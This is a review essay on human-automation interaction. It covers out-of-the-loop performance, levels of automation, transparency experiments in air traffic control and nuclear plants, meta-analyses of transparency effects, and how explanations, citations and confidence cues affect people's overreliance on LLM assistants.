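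Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the argument with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the expert system failed, people took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness probably fell because people shifted from active to passive processing. According to Manzey and colleagues, the slowdown was greatest in a group whose expert system worked by consent, which supports Kaber and Endsley's low opinion of approval as a form of involvement. But this result does not show whether people would have noticed a wrong recommendation, because it measures only how fast they decided once they were working alone again.

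### Ten ways to divide a task

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided control more finely. They separated four jobs (monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out) and combined them into ten levels. These five show the range:

| Level | Generates options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Control | Person | Person | Person |
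| Action Support | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch Processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Automated Decision Making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Supervisory Control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper describes what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In half of the ten-minute trials, the automation handed over control three times at random moments, for a minute each time.

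While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their decisions, as in Action Support and Batch Processing. They missed the most boxes under Manual Control. After a handover, they recovered better if they had carried out the actions themselves. They took longer to regain control, and then dealt with fewer boxes, after Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, where they had lined up boxes in advance.

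The Batch Processing result is hard to reconcile with the generation effect. Those students had thought of every option and made every choice, so they should have understood the situation very well. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning ahead drew the students' attention to later boxes and away from what was happening at that moment.

Students had a better grasp of the task's priorities and progress when the computer made some or all of the choices, even under Full Automation, than when they made all the choices themselves. Kaber and Endsley think the extra work left students less time to look at the screen, so an active operator can apparently be too busy producing answers to follow what is going on.

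Neither result is strong evidence. If the students were spread evenly, there were only six trials with handovers at each level. The "failures" were switches to manual control, so the experiment tested recovery but not whether anyone would notice a wrong action.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Designers could also keep the automation but occasionally give the task back to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation handled the engine readings, and they had to notice when the automation failed.

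In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. The control groups had automation throughout. Everyone detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes, both groups that had worked manually detected significantly more.

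This is the best evidence for keeping people active, because it measures detection directly. The added work also looks modest, at ten minutes out of 90 on one task out of three.

It is less clear why the manual spell worked. Ten minutes with the engine readings could have refreshed people's knowledge of what normal looks like, or simply reminded them to watch the readings. If a reminder is enough, there are simpler ways to give one. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments on the life-support task in which people who had seen the aid fail in training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having one group do the engine task by hand while another only checks the readings with the automation still running.

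The timing of the handover also matters. A conference chapter on adaptive automation from the late 1990s reports that switching tasks between person and computer improved monitoring when the switches suited the operator's workload. When the switches suited it poorly, people did no better than a control group with fixed automation, and sometimes worse. Workload can also stay raised for a while after a switch, so a system that returns a task at a busy moment may lose the benefit the switch was meant to produce.

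### Finding a conflict before resolving it

NASA tested whether air traffic controllers resolve conflicts better when they detect them themselves. Eight retired controllers, averaging about 25 years' experience, worked under two conditions. In one, they watched an ordinary radar display, pressed a key when they believed two aircraft were in conflict, and then resolved the conflict. In the other, the screen showed no traffic until automation detected a conflict, then showed all the aircraft with the conflicting pair highlighted.

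In the first analysis, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, found that controllers gave a resolving instruction within 30 seconds for 59% of the conflicts they found themselves and 49% of those the automation found. The gap was slightly wider in heavier traffic, at 64% against 51%.

In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues found that the advantage almost disappeared when they looked only at the hour-long runs. The figures below are averages across the two traffic levels.

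| Hour-long runs | Automation found the conflict | Controller found the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved within 30 seconds | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to resolve | 45 s | 68 s |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 72% | 76% |
| Time to answer them correctly | 7.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Workload, 1 to 6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Only the differences in workload and in the time to answer questions were statistically significant. Controllers who had found the conflicts worked noticeably harder and knew the traffic well enough to answer about one second faster. Mercer and colleagues accept that such a small difference in time may mean little in practice.

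The resolution times are hard to compare. A controller who pressed the key had already been studying the two aircraft and might have had a solution in mind, whereas a controller facing a blank screen started from nothing. The newly visible traffic was also cluttered with overlapping labels. Both differences would favor controllers who found the conflict themselves, but screen recordings showed that these controllers sometimes waited on purpose so that one instruction would fit into a larger plan, and their slower resolutions may have been better. When the automation found the conflict, controllers tended to resolve it at once.

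The experiment did not include an automation failure. It resembles a takeover after a good warning, so it cannot show whether controllers who search for conflicts would catch one that the automation missed.

### When people are active in the wrong part of the task

In the life-support experiment, people who planned and made the repairs themselves followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as people who only had to confirm it. Planning and making repairs did not exercise the judgment needed to catch the error. Nearly everyone who had been making their own diagnoses diagnosed that fault correctly.

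Only the people who had made their own repairs got better at controlling the oxygen by hand, so being active did help with the skill they practiced. Diagnosis held up better, with no significant change in the three aided groups' share of correct diagnoses when they went back to manual work. Two hours may be too short to lose that skill, or people may have maintained it by opening the readings to check the aid.

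When the aid was right, oxygen also stayed outside its limits longer if people made the repairs themselves. The average was about 140 seconds with the two less automated aids, compared with 103 seconds with the most automated one.

An air traffic experiment published in 2025 shows the same problem more clearly. Its 192 participants used one or both of two aids. The lower-degree aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while the higher-degree aid resolved conflicts itself. Each participant encountered one automation failure.

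| Aids provided | What failed | People who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

When the highlighting still worked, it helped people detect the other aid's failure more often and 23.6 seconds faster. But the people in the last row, who were the most active because they resolved every conflict by hand, missed the most. They had apparently come to look for conflicts where the highlighting appeared. They were practised at separating aircraft, but the failure required them to find the aircraft first.

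Even full manual control does not guarantee that people will notice a problem. In a flight experiment that compared manual with automated flying, participants who flew by hand noticed ice only slightly sooner and did not notice an engine failure any sooner. Several participants seem to have noticed a problem late because they had been correcting for it without realising it.

Less activity can also go with better recovery. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) with a similar life-support task. One aid recommended repairs, and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People coped better with a complete breakdown after using the second aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The veto gave them a fixed period in which to check, while users of the first aid were under different time pressure, so the comparison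 doesn't isolate the effect of activity. Still, it suggests that time spent examining the evidence can matter more than the number of steps the operator performs.

### The benefit compared with the extra work

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured recovery and workload in a much larger experiment than most. In the experiment, 204 students directed simulated air traffic. Half had an aid that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and half had an aid that resolved conflicts. Both aids missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

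Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds faster. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required five-mile separation. But these students did not resolve a reliably larger share of the missed conflicts, and they intervened more often when aircraft were not in conflict.

The differences can be roughly compared in standard deviations. Speed improved by 0.46, needless interventions rose by 0.63, and rated workload rose by about 0.25 (calculated from the reported test result), which was not statistically significant. These figures suggest that people recovered faster with little extra effort, but intervened needlessly more often.

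This looks inconsistent with the 192-person experiment, where people with highlighting alone did badly. The number of failures may explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues' aids missed one conflict in five, so students had reason to search beyond the highlighted aircraft. In the 192-person experiment, the aid failed only once, so people had no earlier failure to warn them. If this explanation is right, leaving people to act on an aid's findings may speed up recovery once they know it makes mistakes, but do little to help with the first mistake.

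Extra work can also undermine the benefit. In Griffiths and colleagues' highlighting group, each point by which people's workload rose above their own average (on a ten-point scale) was associated with roughly half the odds of resolving a conflict the aid had missed, and with taking 5.8 seconds longer when they did resolve one. A two-point rise would offset almost all of the 12-second advantage. These are correlations, and something else, such as a difficult stretch of traffic, could have both raised workload and slowed people down. They still fit Wickens's view that lowering the degree of automation has drawbacks.

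Taking work away can even improve monitoring elsewhere. In *Automation and Free(er) Flight*, Jorna describes simulations in which aids for detecting or resolving conflicts made controllers better at noticing when an aircraft had not acknowledged an instruction. Their pupils and heart rhythms indicated lower workload with the aids, although they rated their workload as higher. An overloaded controller might miss an unacknowledged instruction, but these were not errors by the aids.

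Reviews of adaptive automation, which adjusts how much of the work it does during a task, are more encouraging. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that it helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, but called the research limited. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies and found a modest improvement in handling failures and related measures such as situation awareness (0.30 standard deviations). Workload fell by more (0.50 standard deviations).

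That combination may not be the free lunch Wickens doubted, because the studies compared adaptive automation with either fixed automation or manual control. A system could do better than fixed automation when failures occur, and impose less workload than manual control, without beating either one on both measures. Many of these systems also save effort by taking over tasks when people are busy, which is the opposite of handing work back. Only two of the studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found that people who had used adaptive automation had become slightly worse.

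## Whether the benefit holds for expert crews and across studies

Many of the experiments on transparent displays tested students on tasks they had just learned. These experiments don't show whether such displays help professionals, or whether a display that works in one system will work in another. The research also leans heavily towards military systems. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, nine were military and one concerned nuclear plants.

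### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

That study, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, covers three experiments with licensed operating crews. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant as it appears from the control room.

In two of the experiments, the displays showed what small automatic devices throughout the plant were doing. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes five kinds of these devices. The last column gives invented examples of how each kind could mislead a crew that can't see it working.

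| Device | What it does | What a crew could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action in a safety-critical situation | A pump won't start, so they think it is broken |
| Controller | Regulates a level, temperature or pressure | A tank stays full, so they miss the leak that the controller is making up for |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its operating range | Power stops rising and they look for a fault |
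| Protection | Keeps a value within its safety limit | A turbine shuts down and they blame the turbine |
| Program | Switches a group of components in a set order | Several valves move and they can't tell whether the sequence has finished |

Crews performed better when they could see what these devices were doing, and van de Merwe and colleagues recorded faster responses. This is some of the best evidence that transparency helps professionals. But faster responses don't show that a crew would catch a device doing the wrong thing.

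The other experiment, from 2009, used much more extensive automation. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring for deviations while systems were normal. The operators followed its work on dedicated displays and were to support it when a system failed.

Transparency did not bring the same benefits in this experiment. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite it as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. If those tasks include watching the plant for deviations, the displays weakened the checking they were meant to support. Rajabiyazdi, in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, summarizes the experiment as finding that disclosure helped people calibrate their trust but made their performance worse.

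Overload is a plausible explanation, but the experiment differed from the other two in several ways. Besides the separate displays, Jamieson and Skraaning note that the operators were unfamiliar with automation that took active control of the whole plant. People take longer to read a display about a system they don't yet understand, and practice might remove some of that burden. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity. These factors need not bias the comparison between more and less transparency, but they may have left crews with little attention to spare.

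The crews may also have had few problems for transparency to fix. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data from the 2009 experiment for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop. They looked for unusually poor awareness or performance, checked videos and simulator logs, interviewed the crews, and had a process expert press a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. If they are right, the experiment shows that a transparent display can distract a crew that is already coping, but not whether it would help a crew that had fallen out of the loop.

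### When hiding the automation is reasonable

Skraaning and colleagues do not think every automatic system should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects a skid silently, and the driver has no use for an explanation while it is happening.

Boeing treated MCAS, the 737 Max software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, in much the same way. It worked in the background, and the flight crew manual did not mention it. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure indicator for another system. When a faulty sensor set off MCAS, the pilots fought automation they could not understand. The designers had assumed that nobody would ever have to deal with MCAS, and hiding a system is safe only if that assumption is correct.

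The Halden research programme in Norway, where the 2009 experiment took place, has since turned to studying failures of this kind. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes a new series of experiments on "systemic" failures, in which the automation itself may have no defect. For example, it might keep pursuing its usual goal without detecting a failed component, or two automatic systems might work against each other. The experiments will also test ways of helping operators cope with them.

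A display of the automation's goals and reasoning could easily look normal during such a failure. The new experiments test operators one at a time, which makes it easier to collect enough data. But in a real crew, one person can watch the plant while another follows the automation, so a display that overloads a single operator might not overload a crew.

### Large benefits across 81 studies

The most favourable summary of the research is Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023), which drew on 81 studies. Short gives its effect sizes, presumably in standard deviations, the usual unit. A positive number means that adding or increasing transparency raised the measure. Dependence is how often people use the automation when they have it.

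| | All tasks | Routine tasks | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

An effect of −0.99 is large. If error rates follow a bell curve, the average person with a more transparent display makes fewer errors than about 84% of people with a less transparent one. The figure for failure recovery is about 67%. Transparency still helped when the automation failed, but its effect was less than half as large as in routine work.

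The rise in dependence during failure recovery is puzzling. People who depend more on automation that is giving wrong output should make more errors, yet the error rate fell. The two figures may come from different experiments, or experimenters may have measured dependence over a whole session in which the automation was mostly right. Without knowing which, we can't assume that −0.44 reflects an increase in correct rejections. People can also make fewer errors after a failure by taking over more skilfully, even if they notice it no sooner.

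### A maintenance aid and a stricter meta-analysis

Rajabiyazdi, whom Jamieson mentored during a doctorate, reached a much less favourable conclusion, based partly on an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students used a decision aid to plan maintenance of a hydraulic system. The aid, a machine-learning model, predicted the condition of a cooler, valve, pump and accumulator from sensor data. For each component, the students chose one of three options: no need to replace it, expect to replace it, or replace it immediately.

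Rajabiyazdi compared three ways of explaining the model's output to students: a graph of how much each feature of the data contributed to that output, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi prepared the explanations carefully, tuning the model to make it easier to understand and tying it to knowledge of how hydraulic systems work. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved the students' reliance on the aid, trust, success at the task or workload.

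That is weak evidence against transparency. Each student used every display. A comparison of two displays with 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. All three displays also included some rationale. If there was no version without one, the experiment compared kinds of explanation and could not measure the effect of adding an explanation.

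The meta-analysis drew on broader evidence. Rajabiyazdi screened 660 articles from a search and another 629 from reference lists, and found 46 eligible experiments. Of these, 38 measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness.

The pooled result in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* does not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. It combines ten studies rather than all 30 experiments on task performance, because the experiments compared such different things. One experimenter might add a single kind of information to a display, such as the automation's current status, while another might add three kinds at once. Rajabiyazdi sorted the comparisons by how many kinds of information they added.

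Little of the evidence for this result comes from expert operators. When Rajabiyazdi grouped the ten studies by the level of skill involved, eight were intermediate, one was basic and one was high. When the studies were grouped by whether people had one task, two or several, two of the three groups had only two studies each. With so few studies in most groups, neither grouping can show much about where transparency works.

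### What an average says about a new system

Both meta-analyses produce averages, and Rajabiyazdi's is a random-effects analysis. This method assumes that the true effect of transparency differs between experiments because the displays, tasks and people differ. It estimates the average of those true effects and their standard deviation, usually written τ (tau), which measures how widely they vary.

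A confidence interval shows how precisely the experiments pin down the average. A prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in one new, comparable system is likely to fall, so it has to allow for the spread as well:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of experiments. For ten experiments, t is 2.31.

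Suppose ten experiments find an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.15, and the true effects vary across systems with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so transparency helps on average. The 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new system runs from −0.59 to 1.39. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one system in six would do worse with the transparent display.

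With thousands of experiments, researchers would know the average almost exactly, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.4 to 1.2 because the systems differ. To narrow it, researchers have to find out what makes transparency work in some systems and fail in others.

In Rajabiyazdi's analysis, even the average effect was uncertain. A prediction interval is wider than the confidence interval around the same average, so if the confidence interval includes zero, the prediction interval does too. A designer who adds a transparent display to a new system could then see anything from some benefit to some harm.

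Results vary partly because studies implement transparency differently. Much of this research follows the SAT model's three levels of disclosure, but Skraaning and colleagues found that displays built on the model differ in content, and that a single display may present information from one level as belonging to another. Two experiments described as adding "level 2" information may therefore have added different information.

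Results also conflict on simpler questions. Short describes four experiments that varied both the automation's reliability and its transparency. Transparency weakened the effect of reliability on trust in Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle task, but strengthened it in Kaltenbach and Dolgov's coffee-manufacturing task. The other two experiments found no interaction. An average of all four might be near zero, which would not describe either system where transparency changed how people responded to reliability.

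### Why the two analyses disagree

The results are less contradictory than they look, because failing to establish an average benefit does not show that there is none. If the true average effect were 0.50 and effects varied widely, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.80 between experiments, ten experiments with about 64 people each would typically give a confidence interval from about 0 to 1, so a useful benefit could go undetected.

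Several choices also make the two analyses' results differ, including how each defines transparency. Short, citing Sargent and colleagues, counts an explanation of how the system works, the automation's rating of its own confidence, and the raw data behind its output. Rajabiyazdi required the display to disclose information about the automation. The vertical display that helped air traffic controllers catch a bad manoeuvre is transparent under Short's broader definition, but it mainly showed traffic, so it might not qualify under Rajabiyazdi's. If displays that let people check the automation independently work better than displays of its reasoning, the broader definition will give a larger average effect.

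The measured benefit also depends on the size of the change. In Mercado's experiment, the full set of additions raised the correct rejection rate about twice as much as each single step did, so an analysis restricted to single additions would show only the smaller gains. Rajabiyazdi notes that Sargent and colleagues do not specify their basis for comparing studies, so their average may mix small additions with complete redesigns.

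The outcomes measured also differ. Sargent and colleagues' largest benefit was in error rates, while "task performance" can include speed or the number of targets found. If a display prevents errors but takes longer to read, it would reduce error rates and could still worsen task performance. Error rates, like overall accuracy, can also improve just because people agree with the automation more often.

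Rajabiyazdi also required studies to be randomised controlled trials in situations that involved uncertainty and vulnerability. These strict criteria make the pooled experiments more comparable but leave fewer of them.

Both pooled analyses have ties to people with a known position in the debate. Wickens, the leading advocate of the view that transparency brings benefits without a trade-off, co-wrote the favourable analysis. Jamieson, a prominent critic of the lumberjack pattern, mentored the author of the sceptical one. Nothing suggests that either side mishandled its data, but deciding what to include required judgement, so a third group should repeat the work with both sets of inclusion rules.

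Rajabiyazdi acknowledges limits to the stricter analysis. Some experimenters reported their results incompletely, selectively, or in a form unsuitable for pooling. Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the results on trust, workload or situation awareness, or assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. Publication bias would usually make transparency look better than it is, and the same concern applies to any average drawn from the published literature.

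Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments and found a gain in accuracy. This result is newer but much narrower, because every experiment used the vehicle task. Pooling experiments on the same task is a good way to detect a small effect, and it avoids most of the variation that troubled Rajabiyazdi. But the result applies to students choosing between two vehicles, and the gain came from accepting correct advice more often.

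### How little of the evidence concerns failures

Rajabiyazdi does not report how many of the ten studies tested a rare or first failure, and Short gives no such count for the 81. Sargent and colleagues' error rates allow a rough guess. The overall effect of −0.99 is very close to the routine effect of −1.02 and far from the −0.44 for failure recovery. If the overall figure is approximately a weighted average of the other two, failure recovery received only about 5% of the weight:

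(1.02 − 0.99) / (1.02 − 0.44) ≈ 0.05

Five per cent of 81 studies is about four, or fewer if some of the 81 did not measure errors. This is only a rough estimate, because weights in a meta-analysis also depend on the size of each study. In some of those few studies, the automation may have failed repeatedly, as it did in Mercado's experiment, and people may have learned to expect it.

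## Explaining the answers of AI assistants

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. Someone who asks it a question is in much the same position as an operator with a decision aid. The answer is usually right, checking it takes effort, and the person has to live with the result if it is wrong. Designers have proposed similar remedies too:

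| For operators | For users of an assistant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The automation's reasoning | A rationale | Supporting details, or the steps leading to the answer |
| Raw data | A cited source | A link to a page that settles the question |
| A confidence display | Expressed confidence | "I'm fairly sure", or highlighting on uncertain words |
| Keeping the operator active | Cognitive forcing | Users have to give their own answer first |

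Researchers in this field mostly measure overreliance, the share of wrong answers that people accept. It is 1 minus the correct rejection rate.

### Early experiments with AI explanations

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on logic problems and on judging the tone of texts. The AI was about as good at these tasks as the people were. If it had been much better, explanations that merely persuaded people to follow its advice would have raised their scores. According to the summary of this work in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their decisions beyond what the advice alone achieved. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it, which is another example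 of the failure-recovery penalty.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly on decision-making tasks. Explaining the AI's answers made no reliable difference. But matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, and a team can fall short of it by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

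### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues and Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give similar reasons for these disappointing results. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. A person with AI advice can accept it, check it or do the task alone.
2. People check only if they expect the benefit to be worth the effort.
3. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as the task, many people will just accept the advice.
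4. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it lets people find an error for less effort than redoing the task.
5. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which does not make errors easier to find.
6. Most explanations therefore do not reduce overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how effort affects people's reliance on AI in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got only the answer, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

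Mazes suit this argument unusually well because following a highlighted path to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than searching for a path. Few real questions have answers that are so much easier to check than to find.

To support the claim about most explanations, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people with AI did better than people or AI alone. None of the other 24 tasks clearly showed this benefit. But Fok and Weld knew the experiments' results when they sorted the tasks, and deciding whether an explanation lets people verify an answer takes judgement. Someone who hasn't seen the results should repeat the sorting.

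For a worked example, suppose an employee asks an assistant whether the company will pay for a taxi from the airport. The company's 40 pages of travel rules allow taxis only after 10 p.m., and the employee landed at 6 p.m. The assistant wrongly answers yes, and could support the answer in either of these ways:

- **Rationale:** "The company pays reasonable travel costs on business trips. A taxi from the airport is a normal travel cost, so you can claim it."
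- **Citation:** a link to the rule on airport taxis.

The rationale is easy to read and its first sentence is true, but it does not mention the time limit. To find the error with only the rationale, the employee would have to read the rules, which is the original task. The citation leads straight to the sentence that contradicts the answer.

Suppose that one in ten of the assistant's answers is wrong, and that acting on a wrong one is as bad for the employee as losing an hour of work. The expected time saved by a check is the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times 60 minutes.

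| Check | Time it takes | Chance of finding an error | Expected saving | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all the rules | 10 min | 100% | 6 min | No |
| Study the rationale | 0.5 min | 5% | 0.3 min | No |
| Open the citation | 0.5 min | 90% | 5.4 min | Yes |

When the assistant gives only a rationale, accepting its answer unchecked is sensible. If the stakes were ten times higher, reading all the rules would also be worthwhile. If the assistant were wrong only once in 200 answers, even spending half a minute to open the citation would not be worthwhile. People can therefore stop making even quick checks as assistants improve, just as operators stop monitoring reliable automation.

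A citation also has to lead to the passage that decides the question. If the link went to a general rule about "reasonable travel costs", the employee would find a real page that seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

### Rationales and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer that the experimenters had prepared with commercial assistants. Half of these answers were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

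| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time when right | Time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 63 s | 53 s |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 65 s | 63 s |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 74 s | 83 s |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 78 s | 86 s |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, as in Bansal's experiment. Sources helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but people took longer, especially when the answer was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers. People who saw only the answer accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

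Which version leads to the most correct decisions depends on how often the assistant is right. If people kept accepting answers at these rates, sources alone would do best with an assistant that was right half of the time. With an assistant that was right more than about 57% of the time, sources with an explanation would do better overall, although people would accept more wrong answers. In that case, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would add the explanation.

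Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked rejected it 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click, and 20% when there were no sources. These comparisons don't show how much clicking itself helped, because people chose when to do it. Even those who clicked accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

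Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for instance, answered yes but put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Rough division is enough to spot the contradiction about Brazil, so making an error easy to find does not ensure that people find it. Because only three explanations were contradictory, some of the difference may come from the particular questions.

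### Displayed reasoning

Many newer models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users a summary instead of the full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared both with other kinds of explanation. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged whether a model had correctly solved difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The last column applies the signal detection formulas to the group averages.

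| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. People with traces also distinguished right from wrong answers at least as well as people who saw arguments for and against, the format that Palod and colleagues recommend. In the Australian vehicle task, too, a fuller display led people to accept more good advice but not to catch more errors.

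Showing people both sides of the argument is still promising, because those who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the seven-point difference from the group with no explanation is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

People also seem to have treated the quality of a trace as evidence that the answer was right. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. Their judgements were more accurate when they found it unhelpful (67% against 56%), because those answers were mostly wrong. This is an exception to the claim that explanations reduce overreliance only by making answers easier to check, since a confusing explanation can put people off a wrong answer without helping them find the error.

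Whether people can find a mistake within a trace is a separate matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in reasoning written by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. The reasoning came in six formats, including these:

| Format | Planted errors located | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged | Chosen as favourite |
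|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 96% | 8% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 91% | 21% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57% | 19% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 52% | 17% | 14% |

People did best with plain steps, although slightly more of them preferred a plan. The percentages for plain steps would fit 21 errors found out of 22 and two false alarms in 26, so a few people answering differently could have changed the ranking. The errors also came from a different mix of tasks in some formats. More usefully, the results show that people can find almost every error in a short, plain argument when asked to look. In ordinary use nobody asks them to, and the error may be a consideration missing from all the steps.

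Highlighting can make such checks quicker. In an experiment described in *HoT* (2025), 63 students verified answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when highlights marked the facts from the question that the answer used. The highlights lower the effort of checking, but they would also speed up a user who only glanced at them and agreed.

### How confident the assistant sounds

A model's internal probabilities often contain useful information about whether its answer is right, but users see only the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches people. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the model's own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time. For people who had read the models' ordinary explanations, the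 figure was only 59–60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Openings such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence as intended. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, where people were much better at judging which answers were likely to be right.

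However, their own answers did not improve. Participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know what to replace it with. A warning is more useful to people who can consult another source.

These experiments used older models, and a model's internal confidence may itself be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An assistant that faithfully reported its confidence would therefore reassure people too much on hard questions, where they most need a warning.

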